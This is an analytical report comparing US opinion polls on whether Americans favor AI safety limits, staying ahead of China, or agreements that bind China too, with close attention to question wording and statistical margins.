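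But if the worry is about China in general, a high score is weak evidence of someone's views on AI policy. The same person might give a 10 to a Chinese lead in shipbuilding and have no view on whether AI companies should pass safety tests. RAND also notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use the Chinese-founded app TikTok. The people who use these apps may not be the ones who worry most. Still, many Americans use Chinese technology when it's convenient, which is a reason not to treat the ratings as a measure of what people would sacrifice.

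Americans' beliefs about the state of the race support the case better. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. The year before, Gallup found that only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, by comparison, nearly half thought their country was ahead of Russia in space.

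These results weaken the explanation that large majorities support safety rules because they feel America has time to spare, since few people feel that way. Someone who thinks China is level or ahead should expect a one-sided pause to leave the US further behind, which is the loss Trump and Sacks warn about. But they could also conclude that strict rules can't be why the US is losing, because the race is already going badly without them. Pew did not ask people what conclusions they drew from China being ahead.

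### When falling behind is the price

RAND, Pew and the Associated Press all let people value the lead at no cost. Public First did not. It asked Americans to choose between two policies:

- The United States should seek to stay at the technological frontier, developing new systems rapidly so that it has the most powerful ones in the world.
- The United States should develop new systems responsibly, even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead.

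The frontier option won by 43% to 35%, and 22% did not choose. Dupont and colleagues published the result in May 2024 without giving the interview dates or the size of the American sample. Their questions about the coming presidential election, with Joe Biden still the expected Democratic candidate, suggest that they did the interviews not long before publication. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the eight-point lead would be about 5.5 points, so the lead is probably real even if the sample was modest.

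This is the best published evidence that Americans put staying ahead of China first. Respondents who chose caution had to accept that China might lead, and more people refused that trade-off than accepted it. In the same research, majorities had backed several AI rules, including legal liability for AI companies (64%) and compulsory disclosure of safety testing (60%). Dupont and colleagues added the forced choice to test how firm that support was, and describe the answers as "much more mixed".

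However, the wording probably favored the frontier option. Public First listed two drawbacks of the responsible option, slower development and a Chinese lead, but none of the frontier option, such as possibly fewer safety tests or more accidents. The word "letting" also makes a Chinese lead sound like a surrender. The appeal of the word "responsibly" may have partly offset this bias. Because Public First asked only one version of the question, the effect of more balanced wording is unknown.

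It is also unclear how fast the 43% wanted AI development to go. Public First asked elsewhere whether, given the benefits and risks of advanced AI, the country should speed up its development. Only a small minority said yes, while about a third wanted to keep the current pace and another third wanted to slow down. Many of the 43% must therefore have been content with the pace of 2024. They wanted America to keep going, which is a weaker position than wanting it to drop the rules and race.

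When people explained their choices in their own words, those who chose the frontier tended to cite the danger of letting a rival get ahead. "If we put limits on they will pass us," one man wrote. Those who chose responsible development had a wider range of worries, from deepfakes to Congress's failure to regulate the internet in the 1990s. One of them also saw China as a threat, but thought "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok". When Public First showed respondents arguments for each side, they agreed with both sets almost equally. The public seems to find the choice hard and not to have settled on beating China.

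The age of the result matters too. America's New Majority Project, whose voters also feared Chinese leadership more, polled in May 2024, while the RMG Research and Change Research polls of spring 2026 leaned the other way. The questions differ too much to prove that opinion changed. But the claim that Americans would choose the lead over limits relies on polls more than two years old, taken before the AI systems and accidents that voters now read about.

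### The Politico polls of 2026

Politico's September 2026 poll, which Public First also conducted, tested the case again with online interviews of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. The timing was bad for anyone arguing against a slowdown, because current and former Anthropic employees had been warning in public that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down.

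Blaze Media reports that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% saw a moderate risk. Together they make up the 63% in Politico's headline finding. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news report on the poll, says another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none.

Although 63% of Americans see a real chance that AI will destroy humanity, Politico found them split over slowing down and perhaps falling behind. It wrote, in a passage that Goddard quotes, that many "also prioritize maintaining a lead over other countries, including China". This result supports the view of people who put the lead first more strongly than RAND's does. It suggests that worry about China can keep people from supporting a slowdown even when they take the danger seriously.

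The numbers are less favorable to this case than the word "split" suggests. In Blaze Media's account, 48% thought the country should pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% thought development should continue, and 22% didn't know. Neither side had a majority, but the pause led by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points on that lead. Blaze Media does not reproduce the question, so it is not certain that respondents had to accept falling behind, though Politico's description of the split suggests that they did. If so, the poll is evidence against the case, since more people would pause and risk the lead than would continue. If the pause question left China out, the figures don't measure the trade-off, and the size of the split that Politico describes has not been published.

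Some of the result supports the case either way. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% of respondents saw the risk but did not choose a pause. That is about a quarter of those who saw it. Some of them may have been thinking of China, but others may have doubted that a pause would work, or used "moderate" to mean a risk too remote to act on.

Politico had asked a better-balanced question earlier in the year. Politico's *Poll*, an article on Trump's AI agenda, describes a choice between making AI safe and well regulated, "even if that means China develops faster", and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Each option has a stated drawback, unlike in Public First's 2024 question. The article gives results only for people who voted for Trump, and racing China did not win a majority among either his MAGA voters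 or his other voters. Trump's voters are probably among the most receptive to his argument, so this seriously weakens the claim that the whole public puts beating China first.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and lead author of the AI Action Plan, drew a more modest conclusion from the results. He told Politico that most Republican voters do not accept that no regulation would be best, but he also thought that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". His conclusion is easier to defend than RAND's, but it considerably weakens the case against strict rules because it is compatible with most of the rules that the polls have tested.

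### Wanting the lead without wanting speed

Few Americans want AI to move faster, although many should if they put staying ahead first, especially as so few think their country is in front. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 16% were not sure and 2% said it was too slow. Pew asked about AI in general, so some people may have been thinking of Chinese AI as well as American. Even so, 43% told Pew four months later that leading was extremely or very important, and nearly all of them must either accept the current pace, want a slower one or have no opinion about it.

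Few people reject regulation outright either. Balara reports that when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, only about one in ten said it should not be regulated at all. In the same poll, eight in ten chose careful development. Public First's respondents also backed rules aimed at rivals, with 64% wanting to ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments and 53% wanting to track the data centers and chips that could be used to build it. People can favor rules like these because they want to win, so valuing the lead often goes with wanting more government control.

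CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, just after Politico's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. But the preference was to slow AI down, and more people wanted the government to restrict its development than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, which CBS News attributes partly to "the perceived need to compete", along with hopes for medical discoveries and easier work.

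The evidence best supports a limited version of this case. Concern about China appears to limit how far Americans will go in restricting AI, and it makes a complete and indefinite halt by the United States alone hard to win support for. It does not make them oppose a slower pace or safety rules. RAND's ratings, Pew's 43% and the CBS News majority for outpacing China all fit this account, and none shows that people would drop the rules to beat China.

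Some respondents to the CBS News poll wanted American AI to develop more slowly and yet faster than China's. A country with a comfortable lead can do both, but only 12% of Americans told Pew that the United States was ahead. Some of the CBS News respondents may not have compared their two answers. For the rest, the answers make sense together only if China slows down too.

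## The case that Americans want limits that bind China too

If China slowed down as well, Americans could have slower AI without losing ground. Some people think the public wants this, and that pollsters who make voters choose between safety and a lead over China leave out the option most of them would take. *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report by 余 from September 2026, describes American politicians and AI companies as worried about losing control of AI but unwilling to let China overtake them, and voters as much more willing to work with Beijing. The people who signed the March 2023 open letter similarly wanted all key actors to pause together.

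The case that Americans want limits that bind China too depends on two claims. The first is that most Americans would support limits on both countries, and the second is that they would prefer this to either racing or limiting only the United States. A large majority for cooperation supports only the first claim, because the same people may also want rules at home whatever China does.

Some results that sound relevant don't measure support for an agreement with China. Colson's "third way" means guardrails on American companies, with no role for Beijing. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that half of voters told AIPI in 2024 that America should use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI. Those voters backed a limit that America would impose on China through its own strength, without China's agreement.

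### A treaty against autonomous weapons

The most careful poll on an international agreement concerns a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The UN Secretary-General had recently called for a ban. The US government opposed it and had been developing such weapons since 2023 under its Replicator program.

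Before deciding, respondents weighed arguments for and against the treaty. The arguments against it included the claims that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that, if the United States constrained itself and its allies, enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage. Between 60% and 64% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing. The arguments in favor included the risk of the weapons getting out of control and the point that nobody will truly know the risks until armies deploy them. Between 74% and 81% found those convincing.

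In the end, 74% favored having the United States work to create the treaty, along with an international agency to enforce it.

At least 60% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, including the upper-hand argument. If 74% then favored the treaty, at least 34% of the whole sample (60 plus 74, minus 100) found that warning about enemies convincing and favored the treaty anyway. The share may be much higher. Few AI polls can show this overlap, because few let people hear the main objection before they answer.

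Only 7.9% of the people invited took part. Opt-in polls can be off by five or six points, but an error of that size would still leave a majority of about two-thirds.

The result has two larger problems as evidence of support for a deal with China. First, the program's account of the question doesn't name China or say which countries would sign. The upper-hand argument describes a treaty that holds back America and its allies while enemies stay outside it or ignore it. Some of the 74% may have pictured a worldwide ban and others a ban among friendly countries.

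Second, the treaty covers weapons, not AI in general. Banning such weapons would not deprive the public of new medicines or cheaper services, and many Americans don't want the weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 48% of adults opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. That Gallup survey was new in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Very few Americans want to stop AI as a whole. A treaty limiting the chatbots and research tools that people use would require them to give up more, and support for it would probably be lower than 74%.

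Support for the weapons treaty has also slipped, by seven points from 81% in the program's spring 2024 survey. That drop is well outside the margin of error for the difference, which is about 2.8 points before weighting. The 2024 survey covered more than 3,600 registered voters (RCR Wireless, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025), while the 2025 survey covered all adults. This change might explain the drop, but support for the program's five domestic proposals moved by no more than four points between the two surveys, and it rose for two of them. So some of the decline seems to be specific to the treaty.

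### Agreements on AI in general

In 2024, the Maryland program asked about a proposal closer to a general AI agreement. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the report on that survey, registered voters favored having the United States work to establish an international agency to regulate "large-scale AI projects". Such an agency could limit the most powerful civilian systems, which the weapons treaty would not cover. But the survey's summary gives no percentage for the proposal and doesn't mention China.

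Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, polled only Republican voters and found that 77% supported the concept of President Trump directly negotiating a set of AI rules with China, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. Rocco gives neither the question's wording nor the number of people interviewed.

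That figure is striking for a party whose president has said that America should lead the AI race. Trump's name probably raised support among Republicans, though, and people who back negotiations because they expect him to get a good bargain might reject the resulting rules. Still, the poll suggests that the idea of an AI deal with China doesn't repel Republican voters.

### Working with China or winning the race

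From 10 to 14 September 2026, shortly before a US–China summit, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with communications. In the poll, 79% said it was in the interest of US national security to work with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI development and bioterrorism. NTI summarizes the results on its website in *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*.

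NTI's headline result was larger. When voters had to choose between cooperating with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as quickly as possible, 85% chose cooperation. 余 lists several other results:

- 81% were worried that AI could lead to a nuclear or biological disaster.
- 83% supported engaging with China to prevent a nuclear arms race between the two countries.
- 82% wanted the United States and China to agree on shared safety rules that would make it harder to use new technologies to create or alter dangerous germs.
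- 34% said the United States should see China as a rival in AI development.

Taken at face value, the 85% is the strongest result any pollster has published for the view that Americans want limits that bind China too. The question names China and makes people choose between cooperating and winning, and cooperation beats racing by a wide margin. No other poll in this field that offers this choice finds as much support for cooperating with Beijing.

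How much the poll proves depends on its wording, and the accounts of it paraphrase the question. 余 describes the choice in two ways. In one, voters chose between cooperation and winning the race as soon as possible. In the other, they chose between having America manage AI risks "responsibly" and work with China to reduce them, or putting advancing AI as fast as possible first. If the second version is closer to what voters saw, the cooperative option included an appealing word, "responsibly", and voters could have chosen it simply because, like most Americans, they dislike haste.

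Neither version mentions that cooperating might make America lose its lead. Public First's 2024 question did mention that risk, and only 35% chose the cautious policy. The 50-point gap between the two results is a reason to be careful with answers to questions that leave the risk out, but it doesn't measure the effect of mentioning it, because cooperation with China and caution by America alone are different policies.

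"Cooperation" is also vague. It could mean a binding limit on powerful systems, a hotline for accidents or a yearly meeting of scientists. A voter who wants America to build the most advanced AI could support all the looser kinds. The closest the poll comes to a two-sided limit is the 82% support for shared safety rules about germs.

CBS News reports that most adults in its poll with YouGov, which began two days after the NTI poll ended, said America must develop AI faster than China. Some voters evidently want both to work with China on the dangers and to stay ahead of it. These aims are compatible, but the 85% therefore includes people who still want to beat China. The 34% who called China a rival on AI may also have been higher with different wording. If voters could choose a middle term such as "competitor", many who want to beat China would have taken it.

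### When nearly everyone agrees

NTI and ReThink Media had used YouGov for a similar poll about Russia in January 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was about to expire, and 91% of registered voters said the United States should negotiate a new one. That total combines 57% who wanted deeper cuts and 34% who wanted to keep the existing limits, according to NTI. In the same poll, 87% wanted to accept a Russian offer to keep to the old limits for at least a year.

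In May 2026, 70% of adult citizens called Russia unfriendly or an enemy, and 54% said the same of China, in YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026). If this sample and the one polled on the nuclear agreement represent the same public, at least six in ten Americans see Russia as hostile and still want a nuclear agreement with it. This helps the case for an AI agreement by answering the objection that voters who dislike China couldn't want any agreement with it.

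The January result also gives a reason to discount the 85%. Nuclear limits with Moscow go back more than fifty years and have established rules, while nobody has yet written an AI agreement with Beijing. Yet the two proposals drew almost equal support, which suggests many people say yes to any question about avoiding catastrophe by negotiation before they think about the terms. They may not care much about the issue, either. In the January poll, 41% said a candidate's backing for a deal with Russia would make no difference to their vote.

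In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) report that 69% of registered voters thought the government should work with China where the two countries' interests align "rather than trying to stop China at every turn". That share had more than doubled in three years. Their employer, the center-left think tank Third Way, surveyed 1,000 voters with Impact Research from 1 to 7 May 2026. The result gives some indication of how far support for cooperation goes, but the question covers China policy in general, and few people would find the alternative appealing.

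They conclude that voters want cooperation only if America prevails on its core interests and gets something concrete from the relationship, such as jobs or fair competition. On this account, an AI agreement would be popular if it looked like a good bargain and much less popular if it looked like a concession. The 69% figure depends on interests being aligned, and Trump and the companies dispute whether they are aligned on AI.

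### Agreements that might leave China out

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked voters a harder question about international standards. It described a proposal for the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Voters read supporters' argument that the risks cross borders and that coordinating with allies would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read opponents' argument that agreements could constrain American AI and give foreign governments influence over US companies, while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The proposal had 55% support, with 26% opposed and 19% not sure.

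This is a fairer test than NTI's, because voters saw a serious objection that named China. The policy was the least popular of the eight that AIPI asked voters to support or oppose in the survey, and it had the most opponents. Voters backed a bill to require safety tests before release by 71% to 13%, and cybersecurity rules for AI companies by 70% to 14%. AIPI paired each of those with an objection too, but neither objection mentioned China carrying on without limits. The wording differs in other ways, so China may not account for the whole gap. Voters may also dislike foreign governments having a say over American companies.

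The AIPI item isn't clearly about a two-sided limit either. The question refers to "other countries", the argument in favor mentions allies, and the AI Policy Institute labels the result "Coordinate with allies on standards". The opposing argument is based on China staying outside. Someone who insisted on binding China should have said no, so the 55% is better evidence for the first reading, that Americans would accept limits even if China doesn't. For the third reading, it is evidence only that a modest majority is comfortable with international AI rules.

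Gallup's 2025 question about working with other countries is even further from asking about a limit. Vigers and Lall report that 42% of adults wanted the United States to develop its AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% independently. The other 25% chose none of these. So 61% wanted partners of some kind, but Gallup asked how America should advance its AI, and most people wouldn't count China as a friendly country. A coalition like this could exist to outcompete China. The result counts against the idea that Americans want to develop AI alone, but it has almost no bearing on whether they want a treaty.

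| Poll | What respondents judged | Would China be a party? | Objection or cost in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 2025, from the Program for Public Consultation | Treaty and agency to ban autonomous weapons | Not specified | Enemies could gain the upper hand | 74% | Not given |
| NTI and ReThink Media, September 2026, from 余 | Cooperating on AI risks | Yes | Not putting a quick win first | 85% | Not given |
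| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republicans only, from Rocco | Trump negotiating AI rules | Yes | None reported | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, June 2026, from the AI Policy Institute | Shared AI safety standards | Probably not | China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% |
| Gallup, 2025, from Vigers and Lall | Developing AI with allies | No | None | 61% | 14% |

None of these polls tests a limit on AI in general that both binds China and has a stated drawback, which is the evidence this reading would need. The two that include China as a party mention neither a binding limit nor a possible loss of the lead. Support is lowest on the AIPI question, where voters read that China would carry on regardless, but that question also differs from the others in subject and format.

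### Limits without sharing

Americans are willing to talk to China, but most don't want to help it build AI. In YouGov's May 2026 survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, 53% thought they should not, and 36% were not sure. By comparison, 39% favored sharing medical research. The reluctance is therefore about AI as well as China. In the same survey, 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one.

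In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 polling, voters also favored export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries by 64% to 16%, even after reading that the controls could hurt American companies. In a forced choice, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate.

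People who gave these answers could still want both countries to stop building more powerful AI, even if they also want American research kept at home. The United States agreed on nuclear limits with Moscow without sharing its warhead designs. But the public is likely to accept only some kinds of agreement. Voters who want to maintain an advantage may oppose a treaty that holds both countries to the same level or requires American laboratories to open their work to Chinese inspectors. A deal that froze an American lead would suit them better, but China would have less reason to sign it.

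### An agreement or rules at home

The second claim, that people prefer a two-sided limit to a one-sided one, has much less evidence behind it. In the Maryland survey, 79% favored requiring AI programs that make life-impacting decisions to pass a government test before use, and 74% favored the weapons treaty, so at least 53% favored both. The test would bind companies in America whatever other countries did, yet it was slightly more popular than the treaty. Large majorities in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls also favored safety rules that don't depend on what China does. So the public does not reject one-sided limits in general.

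The claim could still be true of more drastic limits, such as a pause or a ban, because America would lose more if China carried on. Pollsters could test this by asking half of a sample about a pause in the United States alone and the other half about the same pause in both countries.

Gallup's weapons questions are a rough substitute. Gallup asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, then asked people to suppose that other nations developed them first. Vigers and Lall report that support rose from 39% to 53% and opposition fell from 48% to 32%. If nobody moved toward opposition, about 16% of adults oppose developing the weapons only if other nations don't develop them first, and about 32% oppose it either way. The first group is smaller but large enough to decide which side has more support.

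The 39% who wanted the weapons from the start may include people who would also accept a ban on them. Gallup and the Maryland program used different panels and formats, so the comparison is loose. But if their results describe the same public, at least 13% of Americans (39 plus 74, minus 100) want the United States to build autonomous weapons today and would also support a treaty to abolish them. The two views are consistent if a person wants the weapons only while other countries are free to build them.

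## How far answers move when China is mentioned

Gallup found that some Americans change their minds about autonomous weapons once they picture other nations going first. The three readings differ first on how many would do the same about limits on AI in general. If Americans want limits even when China gains, few should change their minds. If they care most about keeping the lead, enough should do so to turn a majority for limits into a minority. If they want limits that bind China too, some should also change their minds, but because they are reluctant to stop alone, a concern that a deal with Beijing could remove.

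### One question, asked twice

From 11 to 14 May 2024, McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online for America's New Majority Project. It asked whether they preferred policies that "allow Americans to develop AI technology as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". Sixty-six percent chose limits, 19% chose speed and 15% did not know.

The pollsters next asked two questions about China, judging by the order of the published slides. One was the question that warned of China taking the lead, on whether that or rapid development at home was the greater risk. The other was how far voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to international limits. The pollsters then repeated the opening question, this time starting with "Now". Support for limits fell to 50%, support for speed rose to 33%, and 17% did not know.

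Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, while support for speed rose from 19% to 33% and "don't know" rose by 2 points. The lead for limits therefore shrank by almost two-thirds, from 47 points to 17. If nobody moved the other way, about one voter in six changed their answer, or about a quarter of those who had first favored limits. The sponsor describes the result as 14% of Americans changing their opinion, but 14 points is the net gain for speed. If some voters switched from speed to limits, more than 14% must have moved toward speed.

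Chance does not explain a shift this large. Franklin's formula for two separate polls gives a margin of error of about 3 points, which overstates the error here because the same people answered both times. Limits still had a clear lead of 17 points, with a margin of error of about 3.9 points, though only half of voters supported them.

Voters had just thought about China when they were asked the second time, but the question was the same, and choosing limits still did not require them to accept a Chinese lead. Someone could fear a Chinese lead and still want limits, perhaps because they did not believe that limits would cause one. At least 10% of the sample (43 minus 33) had called Chinese leadership the greater risk and still did not choose speed, though some of them may have answered "don't know" instead of choosing limits.

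### What a control group would have shown

The poll can't show that the China questions caused this change, because every voter answered them, though America's New Majority Project put the result on its website under the heading "Chinese Threat Changes Opinion". As a control, the pollsters could have asked a random half of the sample the opening question twice, with unrelated questions in between. If support for limits had also dropped by 5 points in that group, the China questions would account for only 11 of the 16 points. With 1,000 voters in each half, the pollsters could have detected any effect larger than about 4.4 points.

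Answers can move for reasons other than China. Some people had probably never thought about AI policy before the interview, and an opinion formed on the spot may change a minute later. Repeating the question also hints that the pollster expects a new answer, and the word "Now" strengthens the hint. But many people like to look consistent and will stick to an answer they have begun to doubt, which would hide some of the effect of mentioning China. The hint probably had more influence than the wish to look consistent, so 16 points is more likely too high than too low.

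The pollsters also told voters only what might happen if America slowed down, not what might happen if it didn't. Respondents to the Program for Public Consultation's survey read arguments for and against regulating AI. They were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, but large majorities still favored the rules. Because the survey asked for decisions only after the arguments, it can't show how far people moved, but it is a better guide to where opinion might settle in a real debate.

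The sponsor wanted to show that the threat of China matters, and it chose which threat to mention and when to measure the effect. But it concedes on its website that rapid development "is still a minority position". Only a third of voters chose it, even right after two questions about the Chinese Communist Party, so the true share in 2024 was probably no higher.

Answers to Gallup's question about autonomous weapons moved by the same amount. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, support rose by 14 points and opposition fell by 16. Gallup had no control group either, and it asked people to judge a different situation, while America's New Majority Project only reminded them of a danger. The exact match is a coincidence, but the two polls had different sponsors and subjects, and in both of them about one person in six seems to have changed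 their answer once a rival was mentioned.

### A randomized test from 2018

An older experiment included a control group, which these polls lack. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov ran for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI from 6 to 14 June 2018. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits how freely researchers can search the results for an effect.

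Everyone read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. The survey then assigned people at random to four groups:

- **Control** (510 people): no further text.
- **Nationalist** (505): some military and industry leaders want the government to invest much more so that America stays ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's program to the Manhattan Project.
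- **War risks** (493): the two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't control. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity** (492): the same warning about a race, with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk, saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good if people manage it properly.

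All four groups then judged two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Few later polls have included a drawback for both policies.

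| Group | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist text had no detectable effect. People who read it were slightly less likely than the control group to support more military investment, the opposite of what one would expect from its message. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is around 6 points, so the text may have raised support a little, but probably not by more than 5 points.

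Only the text about the risks of war made a reliable difference, and it reduced support for military investment. The share who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average among people with an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% fall in agreement, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. In their summary, they call the effect slight.

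The nationalist text was a longer and more alarming version of the warning that America's New Majority Project used in 2024, yet it moved hardly anyone. One likely reason is that the control group had also read about a race with China, and both statements named China again. The experiment measures the effect of an argument on people who already have China in mind. It can't show how they would have answered with no mention of China.

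Another possible reason is that the text contained little that was new to readers. In a separate test in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked one random half of the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Some 53% of those asked about China's research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about America's. People who already thought China was strong had less reason to react to a memo about its progress.

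Much of the 2024 shift may also have come from asking the question twice, and a randomized test might have found a smaller shift then too. The 2018 results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because people were judging military spending and cooperation, not limits on AI, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

In the same survey, whether people wanted to invest more in military AI was almost unrelated to whether they wanted to cooperate with China (the correlation between their answers was −0.05). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely, and suggested testing op-eds or videos that do this.

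### Wording experiments since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov put three versions of its pause question to separate random groups. Support ranged only from 58% for the bare question to 61% for the version that began with a sentence about the open letter. None of the three versions mentioned China.

Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the question with much the same sentence about the letter, and 69% supported a pause while 13% opposed it. YouGov's results were therefore 8 points apart in two polls with similar introductions, but only 3 points apart when it gave three different introductions to random groups. The 8-point gap must come mostly from something other than the introduction, such as the format of the survey or who answered it. If two polls differed by that much and only one named China, the gap would not be evidence that mentioning China changed the answers.

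*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more elaborate test, a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States. Respondents judged invented policies whose features varied at random, which makes it possible to isolate each feature's effect on the ratings. They generally preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. Even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which suggests that support for regulation doesn't depend on one particular design.

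American respondents showed no clear preference between national and international rules, which is weak evidence against the idea that Americans would rather have limits that bind other countries too. But international rules need not include China, and the study did not vary what China would do. YouGov's three versions also left China out, so the 2018 experiment is still a better guide to the effect of mentioning China, despite its age.

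### The alternative also moves answers

Pollsters can shift a result without mentioning China at all, by changing what people have to give up to choose a limit. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) set three policies against each other in pairs:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory safety standards beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
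- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Support for the ban was 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was standards. This gap is more than twice the shift in the America's New Majority Project poll, but it could appear without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least will support the ban in the first comparison and reject it in the second. AIPI similarly reads the 63% as opposition to having no rules more than support for prohibition.

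Voters treated data centers the same way. A ban on local data centers won by 57% to 21% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. The identically worded ban lost by 47% to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards, including security standards and retraining for workers.

Smaller changes to a question also move answers. AIPI asked eight questions that were all, more or less, about whether Washington should oversee advanced AI. Support ranged over 19 points, from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for standards over no regulation. Support was 62% for government-led standards over company-led ones, and 68% for a formal review like the one for new drugs over a lighter touch.

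The 2024 shift may also partly reflect the answer choices. America's New Majority Project offered voters only two: "limits", which could mean anything from a safety test to a ban, and development "as quickly as possible". Neither fitted a voter who wanted fast development with some safeguards. Such a voter may have leaned toward limits before the China questions and toward speed afterward, without wanting anything different. Some of the 14 points that speed gained probably came from people like this. If so, fewer than the 33% who chose speed wanted to drop the rules, and fewer than the 66% who first chose limits wanted strict ones.

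### The trade-off questions side by side

The trade-off questions can differ in the downside of choosing limits, whether the pollster named China, and what the alternative was, so a comparison has to separate these. The table includes both versions of the America's New Majority Project question and that group's question about risk. In the risk question and RMG Research's question, the pollsters asked which danger was greater, so the "for limits" column gives the share who were more afraid of rapid or lightly regulated AI.

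| Poll | Stated cost of limits | China named? | Alternative to limits | For limits | Against | Not sure or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Slower AI development | No | Opposing independent safety standards | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Slower AI development | No | Fastest development, with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
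| Fox News, December 2025 (Fox News) | None | Yes | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| First asking, May 2024 (America's New Majority Project) | None | No | Development as quickly as possible | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| AIPI, June 2024 (TIME) | None | Yes | Building powerful AI fast to outpace China | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Second asking, May 2024 (America's New Majority Project) | None | Only in the questions just before | Development as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% | 17% |
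| Shared safety standards, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | American AI constrained while China carries on | Yes | Opposing the standards | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Possibly ceding the lead to China | Yes | Not given | A majority | Not published | Not published |
| Politico, September 2026 (Blaze Media) | Potentially falling behind, by Politico's description | Unclear | Continuing development | 48% | 31% | 22% |
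| RMG Research, March 2026 (Napolitan News Service) | China might become the world leader | Yes | Limited government regulation | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Risk question, May 2024 (America's New Majority Project) | China could become the world leader | Yes | Seeing China's lead as the greater risk | 36% | 43% | 22% |
| Public First, May 2024 (Dupont and colleagues) | Slower development, with China taking the lead | Yes | Staying at the technological frontier | 35% | 43% | 22% |

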